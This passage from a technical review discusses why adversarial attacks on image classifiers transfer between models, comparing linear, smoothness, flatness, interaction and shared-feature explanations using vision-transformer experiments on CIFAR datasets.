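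However, a nonlinear network can have linear features. The features add up in the hidden layer, but the strength aⱼ(x) of each can be any function of the pixels. In Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, for example, the product of two pixels separates the 3s from the 7s. A network could compute that product in its lower layers and store it along a single hidden direction. The feature would then be linear at that layer, although no linear function of the pixels can represent it.

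### The vision-transformer tests

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a narrow layer of m values just before the output. They predicted how an attack from source class s to target class t would affect the other classes. If the attack pushes the hidden values along w_t − w_s, the logit of every other class c should change in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). They compared this prediction with each perturbation's effect on the logits, as estimated from the pixel gradients.

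Attacks on narrower layers followed the overlaps between classes more closely. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 with two hidden values and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 values to 0.34 with 100. With only two hidden values, the possible directions are limited, since any change that favours the target over the original class lies within 90 degrees of w_t − w_s. The narrowest CIFAR-10 network was also much less accurate (58.7%) than the one with ten values (89.3%).

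Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, can also produce this effect. In CIFAR-10 transformers without a narrow layer, it reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the hidden values from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Transformers trained from different seeds had similar overlaps between their classes, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. The account relies on this similarity to explain transfer, but the main transformer tests measure the structure of attacks, not how often they fool a second network. The tests also concern the output weights, and Stevinson and colleagues note that extending the analysis to middle layers, where ILA usually works best, would first require finding the features there.

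### Where the predictions differ from the linear account

If linearity explains the transfer, ConBP should transfer best when β is close to zero and its derivative is nearly constant. If smoothness explains it, a larger β that keeps the derivative smooth but clearly nonlinear should work at least as well. Existing comparisons favour a derivative that still depends on the input, but ConBP's main VGG-19 test used only one value of β. Smoother gradients also cannot easily explain why ILA helps with a ViT-B source, whose activation functions are already smooth.

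If flatness explains transfer, then of two images with the same loss on the source model, the one in the flatter region should transfer better. The linear account gives no reason to expect this. The extra benefit of searching for flat regions should also shrink as the source model becomes more linear. Running RAP on a VGG-19 before and after removing its upper ReLUs could test this.

If interactions are the cause, penalizing them should improve transfer even when the source model is left unchanged and nonlinear and the backward pass is ordinary. The 2022 experiments found this improvement, but the 2026 benchmark did not. LinBP should also lose its advantage over an ordinary attack when the two perturbations have equally strong interactions and harm the source model equally. If linearity helps transfer, some of that advantage could remain.

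For intermediate-level attacks, the linear and shared-feature accounts differ most clearly on which layer of the source is best to use. Under the linear account, the best layer depends on how well a single direction can replace the source's own upper layers, so it should be much the same for every victim. If shared features matter more, the best layer is the one whose features are arranged most similarly in the source and the victim, so it could change with the victim. Huang and colleagues found that the same layer of ResNet-18 worked best against all three of their victims, as the linear account predicts. But those victims were all convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they may also have shared the same features. Victims trained on different data, or with different relationships between their classes, would be a better test.
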